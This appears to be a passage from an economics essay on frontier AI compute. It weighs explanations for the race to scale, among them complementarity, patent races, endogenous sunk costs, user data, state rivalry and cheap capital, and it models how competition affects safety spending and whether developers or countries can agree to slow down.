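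Individual models fit the pattern only loosely. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the operations used for GPT-5 (5.8 × 10^24 against a speculative 6.6 × 10^25). Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well (148 against 150). Threefold annual progress in algorithms would reduce the compute needed by a factor of less than 2 in that time. Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower, so developers also differ greatly in how well they use their chips.

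A steady lag does not test the meek-models argument, which concerns developers whose budgets stay fixed. If followers' budgets had stayed fixed, their lag in months would have grown every year. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the capability gap between Chinese and American developers has changed little because the overall compute gap has changed little. It expects the compute gap to widen in the near term because American companies are building very large data centers while export controls limit Chinese companies.

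### The chip rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may show what happens when followers lose compute. Chinese developers had been using advanced American chips without importing them, by renting them in data centers outside China. The rule requires licenses for access to large amounts of this computing power.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each new model is three months behind the frontier at release. With six months between releases, it is nine months behind when its successor arrives, and the average lag is six months. With a year between releases, the lag reaches 15 months and averages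 nine. New models might also be further behind at release, because Moonshot would have less compute to train them.

If the intervals lengthen, that would suggest copying and clever algorithms cannot fully replace chips. But Moonshot is forecasting the effect of a complete cutoff, and it has an interest in how governments see the rule. Nobody has published how much of Moonshot's compute is overseas, so even an accurate forecast would not show how much a given loss of chips slows progress.

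American developers also made distillation harder at about the same time, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combination as a double blow. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told The Business Times that the release was delayed partly because of safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. A slowdown at Z.ai could therefore come from losing chips, losing training data from stronger models, or both.

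Z.ai, however, responded on November 23 by releasing GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, better design can replace some compute, at least for a while. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* implies that design would replace the most compute on bounded tasks, where compute restrictions only delay a follower. It also implies that on unbounded tasks, those restrictions could preserve a leader's advantage indefinitely.

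Comparing developers that the two changes affected differently would be more informative. If companies that rented chips abroad but did little distillation slow down more than companies that distilled heavily on chips inside China, compute is probably the tighter limit.

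## What else could explain the race to scale?

Developers might keep scaling up even if better models didn't make chips more valuable. They could be racing for one large prize, or matching each other's quality in a growing market. They could want data from their users, have government backing, or have investors willing to pay. Like complementarity, most of these explanations predict that spending will rise with demand, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the predictions differ.

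### One prize for the first to arrive

In patent-race models, companies compete to make a discovery and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered identical companies that each choose how much to spend. A company that spends x succeeds at a rate h(x) per year. Let W be the value of the prize, a the combined success rate of its rivals, and r the interest rate. The company's expected profit is

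W·h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x

In Loury's model, each company pays for its effort at the start, whether or not it wins. Loury found that when more companies join a race between two, each spends less because it is less likely to win. The discovery still comes sooner, since more companies are trying. For a given number of companies, each spends more than would be best for society, because it ignores how its effort reduces its rivals' chances.

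Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and reversed the first result. Their companies pay x per year until one of them succeeds. Apart from any fixed cost, expected profit is then

(W·h(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r)

Additional rivals end the race earlier, which reduces both what a company expects to pay and what it expects to win. They also make early success more urgent, so each company spends more. The table shows both cases for a prize of 100, an interest rate of 10% and a success rate of √x/10.

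| Companies | Spending per company, if paid at the start | Yearly spending per company, if paid until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 21.9 |

AI developers have both kinds of cost. Multi-year chip contracts resemble the upfront payment in Loury's model, while research compute that a developer can stop renting resembles the yearly payment in Lee and Wilde's. So even if AI development is a patent race, more rivals would not necessarily make each developer spend more.

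These two models leave out progress along the way, so nobody is ever ahead. Harris and Vickers added progress in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap narrows. Gilbert's survey of research on competition and innovation, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), explains that other assumptions give other results. If the discovery is certain once a company has done enough research, a follower that is far behind may as well give up. But if past research keeps adding to a company's chance of success, the leader can relax, and the follower may spend more than the leader.

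Experimental support for the Harris and Vickers model is mixed. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind. Kassab and Xie (2025) found the expected order in a different patent race, with tied players investing the most, then leaders, then followers.

A company that already dominates the market has a further reason to hold back, because a new product replaces profits it is already earning. If it earns 100 now and would earn 150 with a better model, it gains only 50. However, it may fear that a rival will release a better model first. Suppose its profit would then fall to 20, while the rival would earn 90. Winning is now worth 130 to the incumbent (150 minus 20) and 90 to the rival, so the incumbent would outspend the rival if the highest spender were sure to win. Gilbert notes that this result can disappear when success is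 uncertain.

The patent-race explanation is weakest on the prize. The winner in Loury's model earns a reward forever, whereas a typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks. The explanation works better if developers are racing towards something more lasting, such as AI that can do most cognitive work, but it is hard to test whether they expect such a prize. Gan, for example, assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, and calculates how strongly speed must affect their chance of winning to make this worthwhile. The contest explains the pace of development in that model partly because Gan fitted it to do so.

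### Growing markets that stay concentrated

A growing market usually makes room for more firms. In his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, John Sutton explained why some markets stay concentrated even as they grow. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. It is exogenous if every firm has to pay the same amount to enter, for instance to build the smallest workable factory. It is endogenous if firms choose how much to spend, as they do on advertising or research.

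Endogenous sunk costs grow with the market. An improvement in quality pays off on every sale, so firms spend more on quality when they can sell more. This spending uses up the profits that would otherwise attract new firms.

A simple version of the theory shows how far this can go. Suppose that buyers spend a total of M and choose whichever product offers the most quality per dollar. There are N firms, and they compete by choosing how much to sell. A firm with quality u, whose rivals all have quality v, earns

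M·[1 − 1/(1/(N − 1) + u/v)]²

before it pays for quality. If all firms have the same quality, each earns M/N².

Now suppose that quality is proportional to spending on quality raised to a power b, so 1% more spending brings b% more quality. Starting from equal quality, a firm gains from further spending until it spends

F = 2b·M·(N − 1)²/N³

New firms enter until this spending uses up all of M/N². Setting the two equal gives

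N = 2b(N − 1)²

The number of firms does not depend on market size. A larger market raises spending on quality by the same proportion as profits, so none of the added profit is left to support another firm. The table compares this with a market where every firm pays a fixed entry cost of 10 and quality never changes. In the last three columns, b is 2/9, so each doubling of spending raises quality by 17%.

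| Market size | Firms, with a fixed entry cost | Firms, if they compete on quality | Spending per firm on quality | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 8 | 4 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 2,560 | 16 | 4 | 160 | 1.9 |
| 16,000 | 40 | 4 | 1,000 | 2.8 |

Diminishing returns make room for more firms, because they weaken the incentive to outspend rivals. The market supports five firms if b is 0.155, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues use for training compute, and almost seven if b is 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative, since customers do not value a model in proportion to the inverse of its loss.

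The theory also requires that quality come mainly from fixed costs. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) showed that differences in product quality can limit how many firms coexist. If a better product costs little more to produce, its seller can lower the price until nobody buys the worse one. Training is a fixed cost, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. The more developers improve their models through reasoning at the time of use, the less Sutton's theory applies.

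Sutton compared twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the sunk cost firms chose was mainly advertising. In a particularly clear example, *Supermarkets as a Natural Oligopoly*, Ellickson found that about the same number of high-quality chains compete in local markets of different sizes, and that quality is higher in the larger ones. Sheldon's *The Biotechnology Sector* applies the theory to an industry that, like AI, depends heavily on research.

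### Concentration and price competition in AI

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found both strong economies of scale and fierce competition in AI. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, had 69% of the market for generative AI, and Google had 7%. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The best models from OpenAI and Google were so similar that users preferred OpenAI's only about 55% of the time.

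OpenAI had cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought leading developers barely covered their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. No developer could recover its training costs at such prices. But early internet platforms also made losses for years, until most failed and the survivors could charge more. Korinek and Vipra think AI developers may be investing in the hope of surviving a similar shake-out.

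Korinek and Vipra expect rising training costs to push the market towards fewer firms. Their figures imply that spending on compute for frontier models had about tripled each year. With a fixed entry cost, the number of firms a market can support is proportional to the square root of the ratio of market size to that cost. If the cost triples and the market stays the same size, the number falls by 42%. Korinek and Vipra suggest that this prospect influenced three deals in 2024, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over much of the business of the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. They could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

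Market growth seems to have kept up so far. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four firms with equal shares.

| | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 4,558 | 2,086 |
| Equivalent number of equal firms | 2.2 | 4.8 |
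| OpenAI's market share | 65% | 34% |
| Share of the four largest developers | about 95% | 81% |

We would expect this decline in concentration if rivals were catching up with a pioneer, but it does not contradict Sutton's theory. The theory sets a lower limit on concentration, and a market that starts above the limit can become less concentrated until it gets there. If the limit is near the level of a market with five equal firms, the decline should soon stop even though the market keeps growing, whereas it should continue if entry costs were fixed.

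Prices also no longer seem close to variable cost. Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter of 2026, after paying for its research, so its prices must have been well above the cost of serving customers. That fits Sutton's theory better than Bertrand competition, because firms can escalate their spending on quality only if sales bring in enough money to pay for it.

### What developers gain from users

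Using a model can generate knowledge that makes the model more useful. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which this knowledge belongs to the developer's customer, a company that adapts the model for its own product. One such company is Cursor, which makes a programming tool using several developers' models.

The model has two periods. In the first, an established developer sets a license fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools it provides. The customer then decides how much to invest in adapting the developer's AI model, and learns to adapt it more cheaply as people use the customer's product. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model, and the customer can switch. The first developer's published tools make switching easier, because the customer can reuse some of them.

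Suppose the two models are equally good and cost the same, and adapting an unfamiliar model costs 100. Experience has reduced the cost of staying with the established developer to 60. If published tools reduce the cost of adapting the entrant's model to 50, the customer leaves. If the developer had published half as much, adapting the entrant's model would cost 75 and the customer would stay.

The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns:

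- With little learning, it is fully open and charges a high fee, accepting that the customer will leave. Xu and colleagues call this strategy "Harvest".
- With more learning, it pays to keep the customer, so the developer restricts openness but still charges a high fee ("Defend").
- With a great deal of learning, it charges a low fee to encourage early use. The experience that the customer builds up then keeps it from leaving, even if the developer is more open ("Dominate").

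A rule that requires full openness can therefore backfire. A developer that would have charged a low fee may no longer be able to keep the customer, so it raises the fee to earn what it can in the first period. The customer then adapts the model less at first, despite the extra openness, and total welfare can fall. This problem may disappear if customers can take their experience to another model.

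Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so their results can explain why a developer would sell cheaply to win customers early, but not why it would train a larger model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a more direct link to training, in which large companies can use data from the users of older models to train new ones. Serving more customers would then improve a developer's later models.

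That effect may not be large. Korinek and Vipra say that quality improvements don't come mainly from user data, and they cite work by Joshua Gans showing that user data can even favor followers if its returns diminish fast enough. They also consider network effects weak, since a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. Customers on OpenRouter leave aging models so quickly that experience with a model can't be keeping many of them from switching, although businesses with their own contracts probably switch more slowly.

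### Rivalry between states

Governments may want their country to lead in AI for military or political reasons that don't affect a developer's revenue, and they can pay for capacity that companies would not have built. A government that fears falling behind more than it values being ahead would also spend more when its rival does, as in the arms race that Milgrom and Roberts describe.

Korinek and Vipra list the main subsidies for chip production. The United States allocated more than $50 billion in 2022 and the European Union €43 billion in 2023, while China's latest state-backed fund was worth $47.5 billion. Together they total roughly $145 billion, spread over several years. Five American companies planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026 alone, so chip subsidies cannot explain most of the spending. The subsidies may make chips cheaper and more plentiful later, and governments can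 also help in other ways, such as by being customers.

States have had a clearer effect on who gets chips. Export controls and the American rule of November 2026 restrict Chinese developers' access to compute, however much they are willing to pay. A state can improve its relative position this way even if its own companies don't train larger models.

### Cheap capital and impatient investors

Companies can also expand because money is easy to raise. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), Kshirsagar and Chen argue that accounting rules contribute to this. They put the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, but companies spread its cost over about five or six. This inflates reported profits, which attracts investors. Companies can use the investors' money to offer low prices and win business customers, who will later find it expensive to switch.

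Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. If the hardware lasts three years, one year's purchases lose $16.7 billion of value annually. But if the company spreads the cost over six years, it reports a loss of only $8.3 billion a year. Kshirsagar and Chen call the difference a "capital subsidy". For an industry that spends $300 billion a year, they calculate a subsidy of $25 billion a year, or $75 billion over three years.

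This counts only one year's purchases at a time. If the industry buys the same amount every year, the subsidy is $25 billion in the first year, $50 billion in the second and $75 billion in the third, or $150 billion in total. It then shrinks to zero by the sixth year, when the industry reports a sixth of the cost of six years' purchases, which equals one year's spending. The subsidy lasts only if investment keeps growing, so companies that depend on it would be under pressure to keep expanding.

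The assumption that chips last three years now looks too pessimistic. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips rose sharply in 2026, which would not have happened if such chips were already worn out or obsolete. A longer life would make the subsidy smaller.

Kshirsagar and Chen also cite an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI companies' revenue in 2030 will be $800 billion less than they need. They raise this shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion by allowing for faster replacement of chips. They divide yearly capital needs of up to $350 billion by a required return of 15–20%, but a 20% return on $350 billion is $70 billion. Dividing by 20% gives $1.75 trillion, the revenue at which capital spending would be a fifth of sales, which is a much stricter requirement than a 20% return.

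The inputs to Kshirsagar and Chen's estimate are also out of date. They assumed capital spending of $250–300 billion in 2030, but the five largest American investors planned to spend almost three times that in 2026. Revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic earned $17 billion in one quarter of 2026, compared with the $200–300 billion they expected from all AI applications in 2030. It is still uncertain whether the spending will pay off, but their figure is a poor estimate of the size of the gap.

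Their account of competition does not depend on that figure. They consider three scenarios:

- Models keep improving with more training compute, and the companies with the most compute keep an advantage in quality.
- Models stop improving much, but customers find it too expensive to switch, so the early leaders stay dominant.
- Models stop improving much and switching is easy, so the subsidy has no lasting effect.

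They thought the second scenario was the most likely, because capabilities seemed to be leveling off. Models have since improved a lot, so the first is now more relevant. In any of these scenarios, a crash might help new companies less than the telecom crash did, because cheap fiber lasted for decades, while AI chips lose value much sooner.

Suppliers' investments in AI developers make it harder to tell how much of the developers' spending reflects demand for AI. If a chip maker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products, chip sales rise before any customer has paid for AI. The cheap-capital explanation would be strongest if developers with similar customers and technology spent very different amounts because some could raise money more easily.

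### How the predictions differ

In the table, models become "interchangeable" when buyers think all the leading ones are good enough and will not pay for further improvement. The predictions follow from the basic form of each explanation.

| Explanation | Chips get cheaper | Serving demand rises | A firm falls behind | Models become interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | More chips for training and serving; total spending may rise | Training grows along with serving | Its chips earn less, so it buys fewer or rents some out | Less training, but serving still follows demand |
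| Patent race | More research compute for about the same money | No change unless the prize grows | It usually spends less and may give up | The race ends unless a later prize remains |
| Endogenous sunk costs | Better models from the same number of firms | Each firm spends more on training, and few firms enter | It catches up or leaves | Training budgets stop growing, and more firms can enter |
| User data | Lower prices to attract more users | The firms with the most users gain the most data | It cuts prices to win users back | Customers stay with the model they know |
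| State rivalry | More chips at home, and limits on rivals' chips | Little change | Its government spends more | Spending continues if a lead has military value |
| Cheap capital | More chips for the money raised, but old chips lose value | Money becomes easier to raise | Investors may withdraw | Spending continues until investors lose confidence |

The growth of AI spending in 2025 and 2026 does little to show which explanation is right. Demand rose quickly, and four of the six explanations predict more spending when demand rises. The patent race explanation also predicts more spending if developers concluded that the prize had grown.

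Firms that fall behind provide better evidence about which explanation is right. SpaceX rented out chips when Grok was struggling, as complementarity predicts. It also kept training Grok 5, which suggests that it was trying to catch up, as firms do in Sutton's theory. This behavior fits less well with a patent race in which laggards give up. But SpaceX's need for cash could also explain the rentals, so this one case can't show which explanation is right.

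Evidence that buyers treat models as interchangeable, whatever their quality, would further separate the explanations, but this situation is easy to confuse with one in which the models are equally good. Korinek and Vipra found the leading models to be close substitutes, but buyers may still have cared a great deal about quality. In that case, a small lead would have won many customers, and the incentive to train would have been at its strongest. If buyers had stopped caring about quality, that incentive would have disappeared. Either situation can produce a price war, but buyers would switch to a better model only if they still cared about quality. On OpenRouter, releases of better models have moved a large part of the market, especially in programming.

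Another useful test would be to see what happens when a developer's serving fleet changes for an unrelated reason, such as a construction delay. If capability and compute are complements, a developer with fewer serving chips than it planned for will gain less from a better model and have less reason to train one, provided the shortage lasts long enough to affect its plans. In a patent race, the delay should not matter unless it also reduces research compute. Under Sutton's theory, it matters only to the extent that the developer loses sales.

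The best test of the cheap-capital explanation is a fall in share prices while demand for AI keeps growing. The drop in technology stocks in October 2026 may provide such a test. If developers cut their 2027 budgets even though they can't supply all the compute their customers want, the cost of capital must have been an important influence on their spending.

### Complementarity can drive the other explanations

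In Sutton's theory, firms spend more on quality in a larger market, and complementarity between capability and serving compute is one reason they would. In the four-firm example, a 1% improvement in quality is worth about 0.45 to a firm when the market size is 160 and about 45 when it is 16,000. The firm needs more chips to serve the larger market, and each improvement raises what it earns from all of them.

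Without this cross-effect, the escalation would stop. If an improvement earned a firm the same amount of money however much it sold, the firm wouldn't spend more on quality as the market grew. Profits would rise and new firms would enter, as they do when entry costs are fixed.

Escalation and complementarity can each occur without the other. A software company with almost no serving costs can also face escalating research budgets, so escalation alone does not show that chips and capability are complements. A monopolist can have complementary inputs without any rival to outspend. Sutton adds that competition uses up the gains. Each developer trains more because the market is larger, but none ends up with more profit.

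Cheap capital can start the race to scale before revenue from customers can fund it. When investors fund a larger serving fleet, they raise the return on training, which gives the developer a reason to seek more money. Complementarity therefore makes spending rise more when financing is easy and fall more when easy financing ends. Similarly, a developer will accept losses now if it expects to survive a shake-out and run its model on a much larger fleet later.

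Government policy can have a similar double effect. When export controls reduce the number of chips a developer has for serving its model, each improvement to the model reaches fewer customers. The developer then has less reason to train a better model, even if it still has enough chips to do so.

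## How does the race affect safety spending and the chance of slowing down?

A developer that spends less on safety can reach a new level of capability sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances of winning by skimping on precautions. In most of the cases it considers, more teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. The model leaves out compute, so it cannot show how cheaper chips would affect the race.

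### Compute for performance and compute for safety

In the contest model of Jensen and colleagues, developers buy compute and split it between performance and safety. A developer that uses X_p units for performance and X_s units for safety achieves

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Performance is p, and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding one. A and B measure productivity, while α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with compute. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe. (These letters have different meanings in earlier sections.) The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, which harms every developer.

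Putting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer uses c times as much compute for both purposes, safety s changes by a factor of c^(α−θβ). If θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so scaling up makes a disaster more likely. A higher compute price makes developers buy less, so it raises safety only if θ exceeds α/β.

This argument assumes that developers cut both uses in the same proportion. But they also change the split between the two, so Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically to check the condition. In an example with α = β = 0.5, where both safety and performance grow with the square root of compute, the threshold is θ = 1. The table shows the chance that neither of two equal developers causes a disaster when A = 10, B = 1, the prize is 1 and the disaster cost is 0.5 for each developer.

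| θ | Compute price of 1 | Compute price of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 32% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 91% | 93% |

At θ = 0, expensive compute only makes safety harder to afford. At θ = 2, it also holds back performance, and weaker systems are easier to make safe. (The levels in different rows are not comparable, because they depend on the units of performance.)

In this model, multiplying both the prize and the loss from a disaster by some number has the same effect as dividing the price of compute by that number. If complementarity between capability and serving compute means that a larger serving fleet raises both the prize and the loss, developers behave as if compute had become cheaper, which lowers safety when θ is above the threshold.

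The sign of the effect depends on θ, for which there is little evidence. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size, which suggests that α and β may be close but does not indicate the value of θ. They also note that θ could be negative for products such as self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless the cars are both capable and safe.

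Competition can raise safety spending when a company bears the cost of its own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers several companies that build products on one provider's model. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so these companies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its customers do not pay it for the full benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophic risks.

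### Subsidizing one developer

A government or a cloud company could also offer one developer cheap compute. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, while a large enough one makes it as unlikely as desired. A small subsidy works much like a general price cut. With a very large one, rivals can hardly compete, so the favored developer no longer needs to focus on performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety.

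That result holds only if performance is valuable solely for beating rivals, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge. When capability and serving compute are complements, even a monopolist earns more from a better model, so the favored developer would keep improving its model after its rivals had dropped out.

For moderate subsidies, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues halve the compute price for one of two developers, where one is twice as productive at improving performance:

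- When θ is high, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping its rival, because a wider lead takes pressure off the leader. If θ is very high, it is safest to subsidize neither.
- When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is safer, because a developer that falls further behind cuts corners.

People may also be more likely to choose unsafe development when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this pattern among participants who chose between safe and unsafe development.

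In the model, subsidizing the more cautious developer improves safety only in some cases. It does so when the winner alone can cause a disaster and the cautious developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. If a developer is cautious because it would lose more in a disaster, subsidizing its less cautious rival is often safer. The subsidy relieves the competitive pressure on the rival, and the cautious developer will not give up much safety to keep up.

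### When can two developers slow down together?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other leading American developers voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two profit-maximizing companies would slow down without government intervention.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability A is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the risk may grow with the distance. Company i, whose rival is company j, earns profit at the rate

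exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where α is greater than β. (The letters change meaning again.) A company's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises both profits.

Two comparisons determine whether the companies slow down. If both race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face a risk of disaster. If a leader slows down alone while its rival keeps racing, it gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it just as much. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing from the threshold by as much as the actual risk does. The table's example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

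| Effective hazard | In the example | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race |
| λ between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both keep pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Both keep pace with safety |

In these equilibria, companies respond only to their current positions. The results about keeping pace apply to companies that start tied at the threshold.

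In the middle region, the companies face a coordination problem. With λ = 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each company's future profits are worth 0.40 times its current profit rate if both keep pace with safety, and 0.345 times if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival always races gets only 0.340 times, so it races too. Slowing down is easier when safety progresses faster, because the companies give up less growth. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

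### Hidden progress and the cost of compute

Companies can observe each other's released models more easily than internal ones. Suppose a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay of L. A company that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

In the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest delay at which both companies will keep pace is:

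| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

One unit of time is how long a company racing at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. When the hazard is low, even a short period of secrecy makes cheating worthwhile. At a hazard of 1 or more, racing is so dangerous that a company would not want to cheat even if it were never caught.

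Development has no direct cost in this model, so slowing down saves no money. Including the cost of compute would make restraint easier. If full-speed development cost 10% of profit and half-speed development cost 5%, the lowest hazard at which the companies prefer keeping pace to racing would fall from 0.5 to about 0.37.

How much a developer actually saves by slowing down depends on what it can do with its research chips. If Anthropic slowed its research, it would still owe much of the $895 billion it has committed to spend. It could use those chips to serve customers instead, but it would have a weaker model to run on them. Falling chip prices also reduce the saving over time, because the same amount of research costs less each year.

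### How fast do companies race when compute keeps growing?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by Gan applies the research equation from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to companies racing from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each company decides how much of its growing compute to use for capability research, and safety knowledge builds up over time.

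Suppose a delay of one month at every company would lower the total hazard over this period by V. If only one of N equal companies delays, the hazard falls by V/N. That company loses r from arriving later, where r is the monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly early arrival improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The company accepts the delay only if

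V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In the main example, with three companies, the right side is about 0.083, and 0.075 of that comes from the prize. Under a common rule, the companies would accept the delay if V were at least r, which is 0.0025, because one of them wins the prize either way.

| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
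| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and fitted κ to the 50%. If the chance of disaster in a race is 25% instead, a common rule still lowers it to 4%.

The common rule cuts research compute more than 800-fold but makes the period less than four times as long. A slower company reaches each later stage with many more chips, which makes up for much of the lost time. Delay reduces risk in this model mainly because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Without that learning, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development.

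Extra safety spending also leads companies to race faster. If all companies must use 25% of their compute for safety instead of 5%, they raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. The chance of disaster falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited research. Gan therefore expects little slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

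If one company alone adopts the common rule, its two rivals cut their research shares from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls, but only to 57%.

Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the companies' payoffs, so they lose nothing by moving a chip from serving customers to research. If serving customers added to their payoffs, companies would be less willing to use nearly all their chips for research. But if a better model made each serving chip more valuable, they would have another reason to develop it quickly.

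*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a related paper, does include customers, and examines whether extra safety compute should come from them or from capability research. Taking it from research delays both the better model and the point when research chips can start serving customers. In the baseline, taking it from customers is better if they will get more than 63.5% of all compute once development is complete. If the research chips are unsuited to serving, customers will get only 45%, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research too. Complementarity therefore affects where safety compute should come from, because the loss from delaying the better model is greatest when many chips would run it.

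### How long can an agreement last?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that agree to pause capability research while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster, which leaves the leader less time to respond even though its visible advantage hasn't changed.

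Inspectors can deter cheating if they are likely enough to discover it in time. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1 from a race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average and there are w months to respond, they miss the cheating with probability e^(−mw). Restraint is then at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1 + (3.2 − 1)·e^(−mw)

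which requires mw to be at least 0.383. That is only a 32% chance of discovery, because cheating that leads to a race is costly. Each country pays 27m for monitoring and gains 1.5 from restraint, so it will accept m of at most 0.056. The time to respond must therefore be at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Gain left after monitoring |
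|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The agreement can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to at least month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, restraint becomes safer and the agreement can last until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement can last only until month 10.9.

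Evenly matched rivals have less time to reach an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for one at the baseline monitoring cost.

Unlike *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this model includes development costs, and the result depends heavily on them. Of the 1.5 that each country gains from restraint, 0.6 is money it saves by not developing. If a race cost no more than a pause, the gain would fall to 0.9 and cheating would be more tempting. The countries would then need almost 27 months to respond, and an agreement would be impossible even on the first day.

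The dates also depend on how dangerous the countries think a race is. The example assumes a 40% chance of disaster in a race, but Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80%. At 80%, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather stay behind than restart the race, so its threat to do so would not be credible. After 6.1 months of safety research the threat becomes credible, and an agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

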